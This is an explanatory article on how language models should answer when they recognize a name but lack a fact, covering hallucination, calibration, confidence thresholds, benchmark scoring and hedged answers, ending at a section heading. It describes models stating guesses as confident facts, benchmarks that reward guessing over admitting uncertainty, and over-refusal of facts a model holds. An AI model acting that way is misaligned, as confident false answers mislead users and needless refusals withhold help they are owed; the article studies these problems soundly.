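# How language models should answer when they recognize an entity but lack facts about it

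## Recognizing a name and knowing a fact about it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Without a search tool, a model answers questions using only its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights hold a great deal of information about famous entities, such as well-known people, books, companies and places, and very little about obscure ones. Many entities fall in between, where the model recognizes the name from training but lacks the particular fact a user wants. It can easily produce an answer anyway. A false answer that the model presents as true is usually called a hallucination.

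Researchers and developers disagree about what a model should do when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. It could decline to answer, answer and state how sure it is, give only the part it knows, or look the fact up.

Suppose a model recognizes the name of a novelist, N. Both N and the numbers in this example are invented. The model assigns a 97% probability to one nationality for N and an 80% probability to a birth year in the 1960s. That 80% is made up of 30% for 1963, 15% each for 1962 and 1964, and about 3% for each of the other seven years. The best single guess is therefore 1963, which is at least twice as likely as any other year but would still be wrong seven times in ten.

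A held fact is one that the model gives correctly in nearly all repeated attempts without looking anything up. N's nationality is a held fact, but N's birth year is not. In this state, called partial knowledge, the model recognizes the entity and holds some facts about it but not the one in question.

If a user asks what year N was born, "I don't know" is an abstention. "Probably 1963, but I'm only about 30% sure" is a hedged answer. "Probably in the 1960s; I don't know the exact year" is a partial answer, which gives as much detail as the model can support and identifies what is missing. If the user had asked for N's nationality, "I don't know" would be an over-refusal, because the model has that answer. (Refusals on safety or privacy grounds are a separate matter.) Whether "I don't know" is a fair reply therefore depends on whether the model has the answer, which the reply alone doesn't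 show.

### How the weights hold facts

Most current models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information gathered at each position. Facts appear to be stored mainly in the MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens an MLP to a switchboard whose wiring, set during training, connects some features to others. When the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are active together, the MLP adds what the model has learned about the man. The weights contain nothing like an encyclopedia entry for N that someone could check for missing birth details. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) traces the idea that MLPs store facts to Geva and colleagues, who described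 these layers as a memory of keys and values in 2021, and to Dai and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that particular neurons store particular facts.

Language models recall facts in stages. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Google's Gemma 2 models, early attention components merge the pieces of a name into its last piece. Later components extract the relevant attribute, such as a birth year, and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. A model can therefore put a name together even when it has no birth year to retrieve.

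There is probably no single place in a model to check for N's year of birth. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells", single neurons tied to single entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of them erased recall about its entity and left recall about other entities intact, though the evidence was weaker in other model families. But *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that individual facts are spread over several layers, and that most facts have at least one alternative set of layers that is enough to retrieve them. The two results are compatible if a small, specific part of the model responds to N's name while the facts about N are spread across layers.

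### Why the name comes more easily than the fact

A language model can recognize a name but lack a fact about its bearer mainly because the name appears more often in the training data. Every review, interview and prize list about a novelist contains the novelist's name, but few of them give a year of birth. If the name appears in 2,000 training documents and ten of them give the birth year, the model gets 2,000 chances to learn to recognize the name and ten to learn the year.

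Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested recognition and factual knowledge on the same names. The study used four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, and the names included 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, told famous from invented almost perfectly at every size, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. Each model then described each athlete in one sentence, five times. From smallest to largest, the models described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes correctly all five times. The grader was strict and could mark an answer wrong because the length limit cut it off. A more lenient grader gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Under either grader, recognition was near its ceiling even in the smallest model, which got very few of the facts right. Famous and invented names are easy to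 tell apart, so the result does not show that recognition is perfect for moderately well-known names like N's.

A smaller test suggests the same is true of companies. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) reports that, across 19 firms, a Qwen model averaged 0.72 on matching names, stock tickers and industries, and 0.42 on past annual revenue. The revenue score is rough because it is based on only two figures per company.

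Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it, and when they fail to give a fact, they have often stored it but can't recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). Google's Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered straight away, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Letting it reason first added about 20 points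 for the least-viewed pages.

So a strong model that fails on N's birth year may well have the year stored in its weights but fail to retrieve it from the question. Whether it "holds" the fact depends partly on how the user asks and on whether the model reasons before answering. Calderon and colleagues also counted a question as passed when more than half of the gradable answers were right, a looser standard than the "nearly all" in the definition of a held fact. Under the stricter standard, the gap between storing and holding a fact could only be wider.

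### Popularity as a stand-in for exposure

The exposure explanation is hard to test directly because most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how often N appears in it. Researchers mostly use popularity instead, often measured by Wikipedia page views, as Calderon and colleagues did.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, directly tested how well page views stand in for mentions in training text. They used OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and counted mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The average rank correlation between page views and mentions was about 0.76 overall, but about 0.10 among the rarest entities. The sampling affects both figures. The sample took the 200 most and 200 least frequent entities of each type and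 left out the middle, which raises the overall correlation, while any correlation shrinks within a narrow range such as the bottom 200.

Other comparisons find lower correlations. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tests a different stand-in, the number of times an entity appears in the database Wikidata, and finds a correlation of 0.29 with the entity's frequency in Dolma, an open collection of training text.

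Popularity is good enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones, but poor at ranking obscure entities against each other. Page views for N also reflect interest in N rather than how many documents give N's birth year, and a better count of how often N is named would not fix that.

### Why predicting text rewards a plausible guess

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly sees a stretch of text and must assign probabilities to what comes next. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that "models are always supposed to give a guess for the next word". The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that followed. If the text is "N was born in 1963" and the model gave 1963 a probability of 30%, the penalty is about 1.2. At 3%, it is about 3.5. A model that put nearly all its probability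 on "a year I don't know" would receive a far larger penalty, because biographies hardly ever continue that way. Over many such sentences, a model gets the lowest total penalty when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

That match between confidence and the share of answers that prove correct is called calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a "70% chance of rain". Similarly, if a well-calibrated model gives 30% to its most probable birth year for each of a thousand novelists like N, about 300 of those years should be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining pushes models towards a weak form of calibration. It cites OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

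Calibration does not prevent false statements. A perfectly calibrated model writing N's biography still has to put some year after "born in", and the sentence reads equally smoothly whichever year it picks. If the model samples from its probabilities, it writes 1963 in 30% of drafts and other years in the rest. If it always picks the most likely year, it writes 1963 every time, with a 70% chance of being wrong.

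Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern lets the model work out the answer. Let s be the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once, m the number of training examples and δ the model's miscalibration. Then, with at least 99% probability, a model fresh from pretraining has

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln m)/√m − δ

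where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday. If 20% of the examples are one-offs and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point together, so a well-calibrated model errs on roughly 19% of birthday questions or more. The reasoning rests on an estimator that Alan Turing devised. The share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be one never seen at all, and on a birthday it has never seen the model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues show the behaviour with Kalai's own birthday. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

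The bound applies to models fitted to text, and it does not make hallucination unavoidable. In an example from the same paper, a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training can move a model toward or away from this behavior.

N's birth year is also not an arbitrary fact in this sense, because the date of a first novel or the people N associated with would narrow the range considerably. That is how a model could assign 30% probability to one year out of a century. A guess about N is therefore informative, which is a large part of why people disagree over whether the model should offer it.

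### Four cases

Recognition and possession of the fact can vary separately, which gives four cases.

| Name recognized? | Fact held? | Example | What an answer can rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | N's nationality | The fact itself |
| Yes | No | N's exact year of birth | Related facts, such as the likely decade |
| No | Yes | The nationality of an unknown author with an unmistakably Polish name | Inference from the form of the name |
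| No | No | The birth year of an author whose name someone has just made up | Nothing specific |

The third row is an oddity and matters little in practice. The important contrast is between N's birth year and the made-up author's. A model can learn to decline when it meets a strange name like the made-up author's, but N's name is just as familiar when the question is about the birth year as when it is about nationality. Anthropic found that in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognizing a name can wrongly switch off a default tendency to decline. Saying "I don't know" about the made-up author withholds nothing, while the same reply about N withholds a decade that has an 80% chance of being right. A wrong year for N is also hard for a reader to catch, since 1962 would fit everything else the reader knows.

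Much of the research on what models know about entities leaves this case out. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. This is a sensible way to get two clean groups, but it would not show that the model lacks N's birth year. N would be discarded if the model got only the nationality right, and would count as known if it got one more attribute right.

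Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people under the name "feeling of knowing", the sense that an answer is in memory before, or without, producing it. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on unfamiliar two-digit arithmetic problems. On each trial, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and computing it, which was too little time to retrieve it first (the design is described in Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997, *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*). Their choices depended on how often they had seen the parts of a problem, not on whether they knew its answer. When the experimenters switched the operator, so that familiar numbers now called for a different calculation, people were just as likely to think they knew the result. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability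 Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs. Some participants had earlier rated half of the cue words for pleasantness, which raised their feeling of knowing the partner words but did not improve recall. Having people generate the partner words themselves improved recall but did not change the feeling. One of the four experiments, which used general-knowledge questions, did find an effect of priming the answer, but it disappeared in a corrected version. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, argue that familiarity acts early and that fragments of the answer contribute later, if the cue is familiar enough. Schunn and colleagues note that the quick choices in the arithmetic task were usually right, because people mostly do know the answers to questions they have met often. The feeling misleads when someone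 has seen much more of the question than of the answer, and a model that has read N's name 2,000 times and N's birth year ten times is in much the same position.

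## The view that a model should decline unless it is confident enough

One view is that a model should say "I don't know" unless its answer is likely enough to be right, with the threshold depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do. On this view, the model should give N's nationality, which has a 97% chance of being right, and should usually withhold the year 1963, which is probably wrong.

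The best-known argument for this view comes from Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also contains the lower bound on birthday errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and adds an experiment on four leading models. The researchers claim that pretraining leaves a model with errors that even error-free training text would not prevent, and that developers then judge their models by tests that reward guessing. If they are right, models guess about people like N partly because guessing scores well, and changing the scoring would help.

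### Errors left over from pretraining

The claim about pretraining goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The proof did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. The 2025 paper covers both by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognizing one.

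Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks a model to sort them. Any language model can do this by calling a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus its miscalibration and a small correction. A model sorts birthdays missing from its training text little better than chance, so its error rate is close to 50% when sorting them and close to 100% when writing them. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it easily sorts correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells a word.

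A model can avoid the bound only by becoming miscalibrated, for example by saying "I don't know" where its training text would have given a date. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that a model should be poorly calibrated after later training. Miscalibration here means only that the model doesn't match its training text, and such a model could still report its confidence in an answer accurately. So pretraining explains why a newly pretrained model guesses at N's birth year, but not why a finished chatbot still does.

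### Tests that pay for a guess

They attribute the finished chatbot's guessing to how developers score models. Most leading benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses 1963 for N earns 0.30 points on average, while a model that declines earns zero. Declining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. Students guess for the same reason on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

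To see how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that featured on prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, for failing to help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations would score 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the review is a year and a half old. Scoring has begun to change since then. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that takes off a point for each wrong answer. But developers cite the headline benchmarks in their announcements, so those are the right ones to look at.

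The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and almost never declined. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

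They also tested whether a developer who found a way to reduce hallucination would want to use it. In their method, the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers in all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also reduced right ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy alone discourages developers from reducing hallucination. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from that incentive, because they didn't train any models under different scoring.

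Better technology, such as search, does not remove the problem by itself either. A model could use search to find N's birth year if some page gave it. When no page lists a person's birthday, search finds nothing, and accuracy scoring still rewards the model for guessing.

### The confidence threshold

If wrong answers should cost something, how sure should a model be before it answers? Give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer −λ points and "I don't know" 0 points. A model with probability p of being right expects

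p − λ(1 − p)

points from answering. This is more than zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who published the general rule in a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject a case rather than classify it. Che, Yuan and colleagues study the rule as a training reward and find that it can push a model into declining everything.

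Here is what a model would expect to score on three separate questions about N.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Exact year (30% sure) | Decade (80% sure) | Nationality (97% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 | +0.80 | +0.97 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | +0.20 | +0.88 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 | +0.70 |
| 99 | 99% | −69.00 | −19.00 | −2.00 |

With no penalty for errors, the model should answer all three questions. At a penalty of 1, it should decline to give the exact year and answer the other two, and at a penalty of 9, it should give only the nationality. At a penalty of 99, it should decline even that, because a 3% chance of error is too high. It should do so even though it knows the nationality in the ordinary sense and declining to give it would normally count as over-refusal.

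The formula can also be rearranged to find the penalty that makes a model answer only above a target confidence t, which is t/(1 − t). A target of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a target of 75% needs 3 and a target of 90% needs 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% target, but a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of 67%. A test can instead give t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This produces the same threshold, and Kalai and colleagues prefer it because it is easier to follow. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

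The threshold rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Suppose the model assigned a 95% probability to its answer about N's decade, but such answers were right only 80% of the time. At a penalty of 9, the model would follow the rule and answer, expecting to gain 0.50 points, but would lose 1.00 on average.

### What declining throws away

One objection is that "I don't know" leaves out what the model does know, such as N's likely decade. A scheme with only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined) doesn't account for such partial knowledge.

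Kalai and colleagues concede that three outcomes are too few, but defend them as an improvement on two, which is a fair but limited defense. Their better reply is their description of the ideal behavior, behavioral calibration, in which a model gives "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". This allows the model to give a less specific answer instead of declining. Asked for N's birth year with a confidence target of 50%, it could say "between 1962 and 1964", which has a 60% chance of being right. With a target of 75%, it could say "in the 1960s". Only at 90% would it have nothing useful to say about the date. They make the same point about students who bluff by writing "September 30" when they can only support "sometime in autumn".

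This reply works, but it concedes much of the original position. A model that names only the decade is giving a partial answer, and it says "I don't know" only when it isn't confident enough in any useful statement. Someone who wants the model to decline even when it could safely name the decade needs a different argument.

A model could answer "1963" and add that it is only 30% sure. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that it may be better to withhold such an answer, especially from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. The hedge does no good if a reader copies "1963" into an article and drops the "30%". A scoring rule cannot determine whether readers do this.

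The complaint also exposes an assumption in the arithmetic, which scores a refusal at zero, as if it did the user no harm. Suppose a refusal loses c points instead. Answering then has the higher expected score when p > (λ − c)/(1 + λ). With a penalty of λ = 1 and a refusal loss of c = 0.5, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. The model should now offer 1963, since a guess loses 0.40 points on average and a refusal loses 0.50. So someone who thinks refusals do users a lot of harm can accept the derivation and still want the model to guess.

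### A pub quiz and a drug dose

The other main complaint is that no single penalty is right for every use. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer usually scores no worse than a blank, so the penalty is zero and the player should guess 1963. If a nurse asks for the dose of a drug and the model is 95% sure of it, a penalty of 9 gives an expected score of +0.50, so the model should answer. But if a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the penalty should be 99. The expected score is then −4.00, and the model should decline. A developer who fixes one penalty for both uses will make the model decline too often in the quiz or answer too often on the ward.

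Kalai and colleagues agree. In their 2026 paper, they point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in study material. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't set a confidence threshold, because it is consistent with any penalty above zero, and so with every row of the table except the first.

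They propose that benchmark questions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and state how many points a mistake loses and that "I don't know" scores zero. The 2025 paper calls this an explicit confidence target, and the 2026 paper calls a question that states its scoring an "open rubric". Some human exams already work this way. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers and said so in their instructions.

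Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in machine learning, but the proposal adds that the test should state the penalty in its instructions to the model. If a test hides its penalty, models that decline often score better when the penalty is high and models that rarely decline score better when it is low, and neither kind is better overall. If the test states the penalty, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it declines. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks, including programming tests, to state their penalties, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

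In the *Nature* experiment, stating the scoring in the question, including a penalty of 1, raised GPT-5's average from 0.05 to 0.18 points a question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The mitigation that had looked bad when measured by accuracy now raised the scores of all four models.

This answers the complaint fairly well for benchmarks but less well for ordinary use, because people who ask about a novelist's birth year don't mention a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The model, or whoever deploys it, still has to pick a threshold for them. A fixed penalty also treats all wrong answers alike, so 1962 gets the same penalty as 1862 even if it is much closer to the correct year.

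### Whether models follow a stated target

An operator (a developer who builds a product on someone else's model) could set a confidence target in the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. Users could also include one in their prompts. A medical service might require 99% confidence, while a quiz app might require none. This is easy to set up, but it only works if models follow the instruction.

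The four models in the *Nature* experiment partly followed their instructions, declining more often as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 without the cure, all four were right less often than the target required on the questions they answered. Their scores were therefore negative, lower than the score of a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Smaller models do much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the share of questions it declined from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly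 at all to the target. Without the line, some of their choices were inconsistent with any fixed set of beliefs, such as declining to give N's nationality at a target of 50% and then giving it at 90%. In one model, up to 40% of the questions showed this inconsistency.

The small models largely ignored the target even when Moon told them how likely their answers were to be correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.04.

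Larger models seem able to compare their confidence with a threshold, though only roughly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to choose an answer to each multiple-choice question, rate their confidence in it and abstain if the rating fell below a stated threshold. The models did use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. When the researchers strengthened the confidence signal inside Gemma, it abstained less, and when they weakened the signal, it abstained more. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of just 10%. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and a model that followed the instruction should hardly ever have abstained.

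An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" therefore can't assume that the model's answers will be 90% reliable, or that changing the threshold will have much effect. A high rate of "I don't know" doesn't prove that the remaining answers are reliable either, as the 91% figure shows.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

An operator can apply the threshold in separate software instead of relying on the model to apply it. The model always produces an answer, a second component estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the operator's threshold. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". The operator can change the policy by changing the threshold, and raising it never lets more answers through. Che and colleagues recommend a related design, in which developers train the model to report its confidence with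 every answer and apply the threshold only at deployment.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built such a system around Qwen3-14B, an open model. They trained the second component on 8,000 of the model's own answers, which they had marked right or wrong, and compared it with a simpler filter in which the original model judges its own answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained component let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler filter, combining results from the 65% and 85% thresholds. Of the answers let through, 14.5% were wrong with the trained component and 23.0% with the simpler filter. Letting more answers through usually means that a larger share are wrong, so improving on both measures means the trained component was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

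The gain didn't carry over well to a second question set, NQ-Open, where the system beat the simpler filter but still scored below declining everything. Moon had similar trouble with a filter tuned on TriviaQA and then used on PopQA, whose questions are about entities that range from famous to obscure. At a target of 75%, the filter did worse than adding the "I abstain" line to the prompt. This result is more worrying because PopQA is closer to questions about N. An operator who wants a 90% threshold to mean 90% would probably have to collect questions from the service's own users, mark the model's answers and tune the filter on those.

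Even a well-tuned filter of this kind can only pass or block the answer it receives. If the model's answer is "1963", with a 30% chance of being right, the filter blocks it at any threshold above 30%, and the user doesn't even get the decade. To provide the decade, the model would have to generate several answers of different precision, such as "1963" and "the 1960s", and let the filter pass the most precise one that meets the threshold.

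## The view that a model should answer and say how sure it is

A filter that blocks "1963" withholds a guess that some people could use. The opposing view is that the model should give its best answer and say how sure it is: "My best guess is 1963, but I'm only about 30% sure." Suppose a biographer of N can order birth registers one year at a time. "I don't know" gives the biographer little idea which to order first. With the hedged answer, the biographer can start with 1963, which has a 30% chance of listing N, and wastes one order if the guess is wrong. Ordering 1962 and 1964 next would raise the total chance to 60%.

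The person asking also knows how serious a mistake would be, which the model usually doesn't. If the model states its confidence, nobody has to choose a single threshold for how sure it must be to answer, whatever the use. Suppose a quiz player and an obituary writer both ask for the year of the same event, and the model answers "1963" but says it is only 30% sure. The quiz player can write down 1963, and the obituary writer can leave the year out. This argument assumes that people notice the "30%" and act on it, and only experiments on readers can settle whether they do.

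### The right answers that declining loses

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the fullest recent case for hedging in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that models have become better at answering factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They suspect that this recognition is hard to improve, and that a policy of declining will therefore always withhold many correct answers.

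Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, so no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the right ones.

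Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, the task closest to questions about N.

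To see what such scores mean in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and scored 0.71 on discrimination. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At a discrimination score of 0.85, it still meant discarding about 28% of them, and the share fell below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or higher.

A 5% error rate is a demanding target, and a looser one would sacrifice fewer right answers. But real models show the same pattern. Yona and colleagues plotted published results on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the short-question test. Most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models that made fewer errors declined often and gave fewer right answers. None came close to combining few errors with many right answers, although the results are from 2025 and don't include the newest models.

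Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. If the model wrongly answers 1963 but flags it as a guess, it has offered the user a hypothesis to check. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hunches, not for knowing everything.

The redefinition captures a real difference, because a hedge gives the reader a reason to check. But 1963 is just as wrong with a hedge as without one, and the model is still weak at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is well calibrated, about 40 of every hundred answers it gives with 60% confidence will be wrong, and the reader now has to find them. That works well for the biographer, who has the registers, and much less well for someone who has no way to check.

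### Matching the hedge to the model's own confidence

A hedge helps only if it reflects how sure the model is. Under the standard that Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty, the strength of the hedge should match how often the model would give the same answer if asked again. If a model answers the question about N's birth year 20 times and gives 1963 six times, its confidence in 1963 is 30%. The flat statement "N was born in 1963" is then unfaithful, even if N was born that year.

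The idea comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who turned it into a score. Each claim in a reply has a decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. It also has a confidence, which is the share of the model's repeated answers that don't contradict it. Then

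faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

Here is how four replies about N would score, with invented figures for how readers take each phrase.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N was born in 1963." | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "N was probably born in 1963." | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "It might be 1963, but I'm far from sure." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
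| "I think that's N's nationality, but I could be wrong." | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

"Probably" is too strong for a 30% guess, because most people take it to mean more likely than not. The last reply loses points because it hedges on something the model knows.

Faithful uncertainty is a less demanding goal than never being wrong. A model that is 30% confident in the answer 1963 has to detect that confidence and put it into words, but it doesn't have to know whether 1963 is true. Everything it needs for this is already inside the model. Yona and colleagues therefore think the goal is achievable in principle, even if no model can ever sort all its true answers from its false ones.

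The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If a widely copied web page gave N's birth year as 1936, a model might answer 1936 all 20 times, and the faithful reply would be "1936" with no hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. Similarly, a faithful "30%" measures how often the model gives the same answer. The biographer can treat it as the chance of finding N in the 1963 register only if the model's repetition rates match how often its answers are correct.

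### How well models manage it

In 2024, language models were bad at saying how sure they were. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three sizes of Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They took one answer to each question and drew 20 more to measure confidence. They then used Gemini Ultra to rate how decisive each answer sounded and to check whether the extra answers contradicted it. With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models hedged, although the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8.

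The overall score weights each level of confidence equally. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, and with the ordinary prompt the five models got between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, but fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included sample answers. GPT-4 did best with the sample answers, at 0.63. Even in the best cases, hedging was only weakly related to confidence. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated every time, and flatly stated others they would have contradicted on the next attempt.

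OpenAI has since withdrawn its models of that generation from ChatGPT, so these scores are out of date. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues still describe models as poor at conveying their uncertainty, but they cite promising results from better prompts, further training and methods that read the model's internal state. They also cite evidence that models that reason before answering express their confidence better, even though some of these models make more false statements. That would fit the idea that knowing a fact and knowing how sure one is of it are partly separate abilities.

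The preprint *Beyond Benchmarks* tests recent models less directly. It had a panel of leading models give verdicts on claims and report their confidence. The models reported high confidence in the great majority of their answers, but high confidence did not go with less disagreement between them. Confidence was informative only across the whole panel, which agreed far more often when every model was confident than when at least one wasn't. A user who asks a single chatbot about N can't make that comparison. The result also bears only loosely on faithful uncertainty, because it measures disagreement between models rather than one model's disagreement with itself.

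Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* came closer to the repeated-question test. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, mostly about British public life, every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated figures as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent. Someone who asks only once, on a day when the answer is wrong, can't see the inconsistency. The changes don't necessarily come from uncertainty in the model's weights, because a chatbot that searches the web may find a different page each time.

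### Scoring a stated confidence

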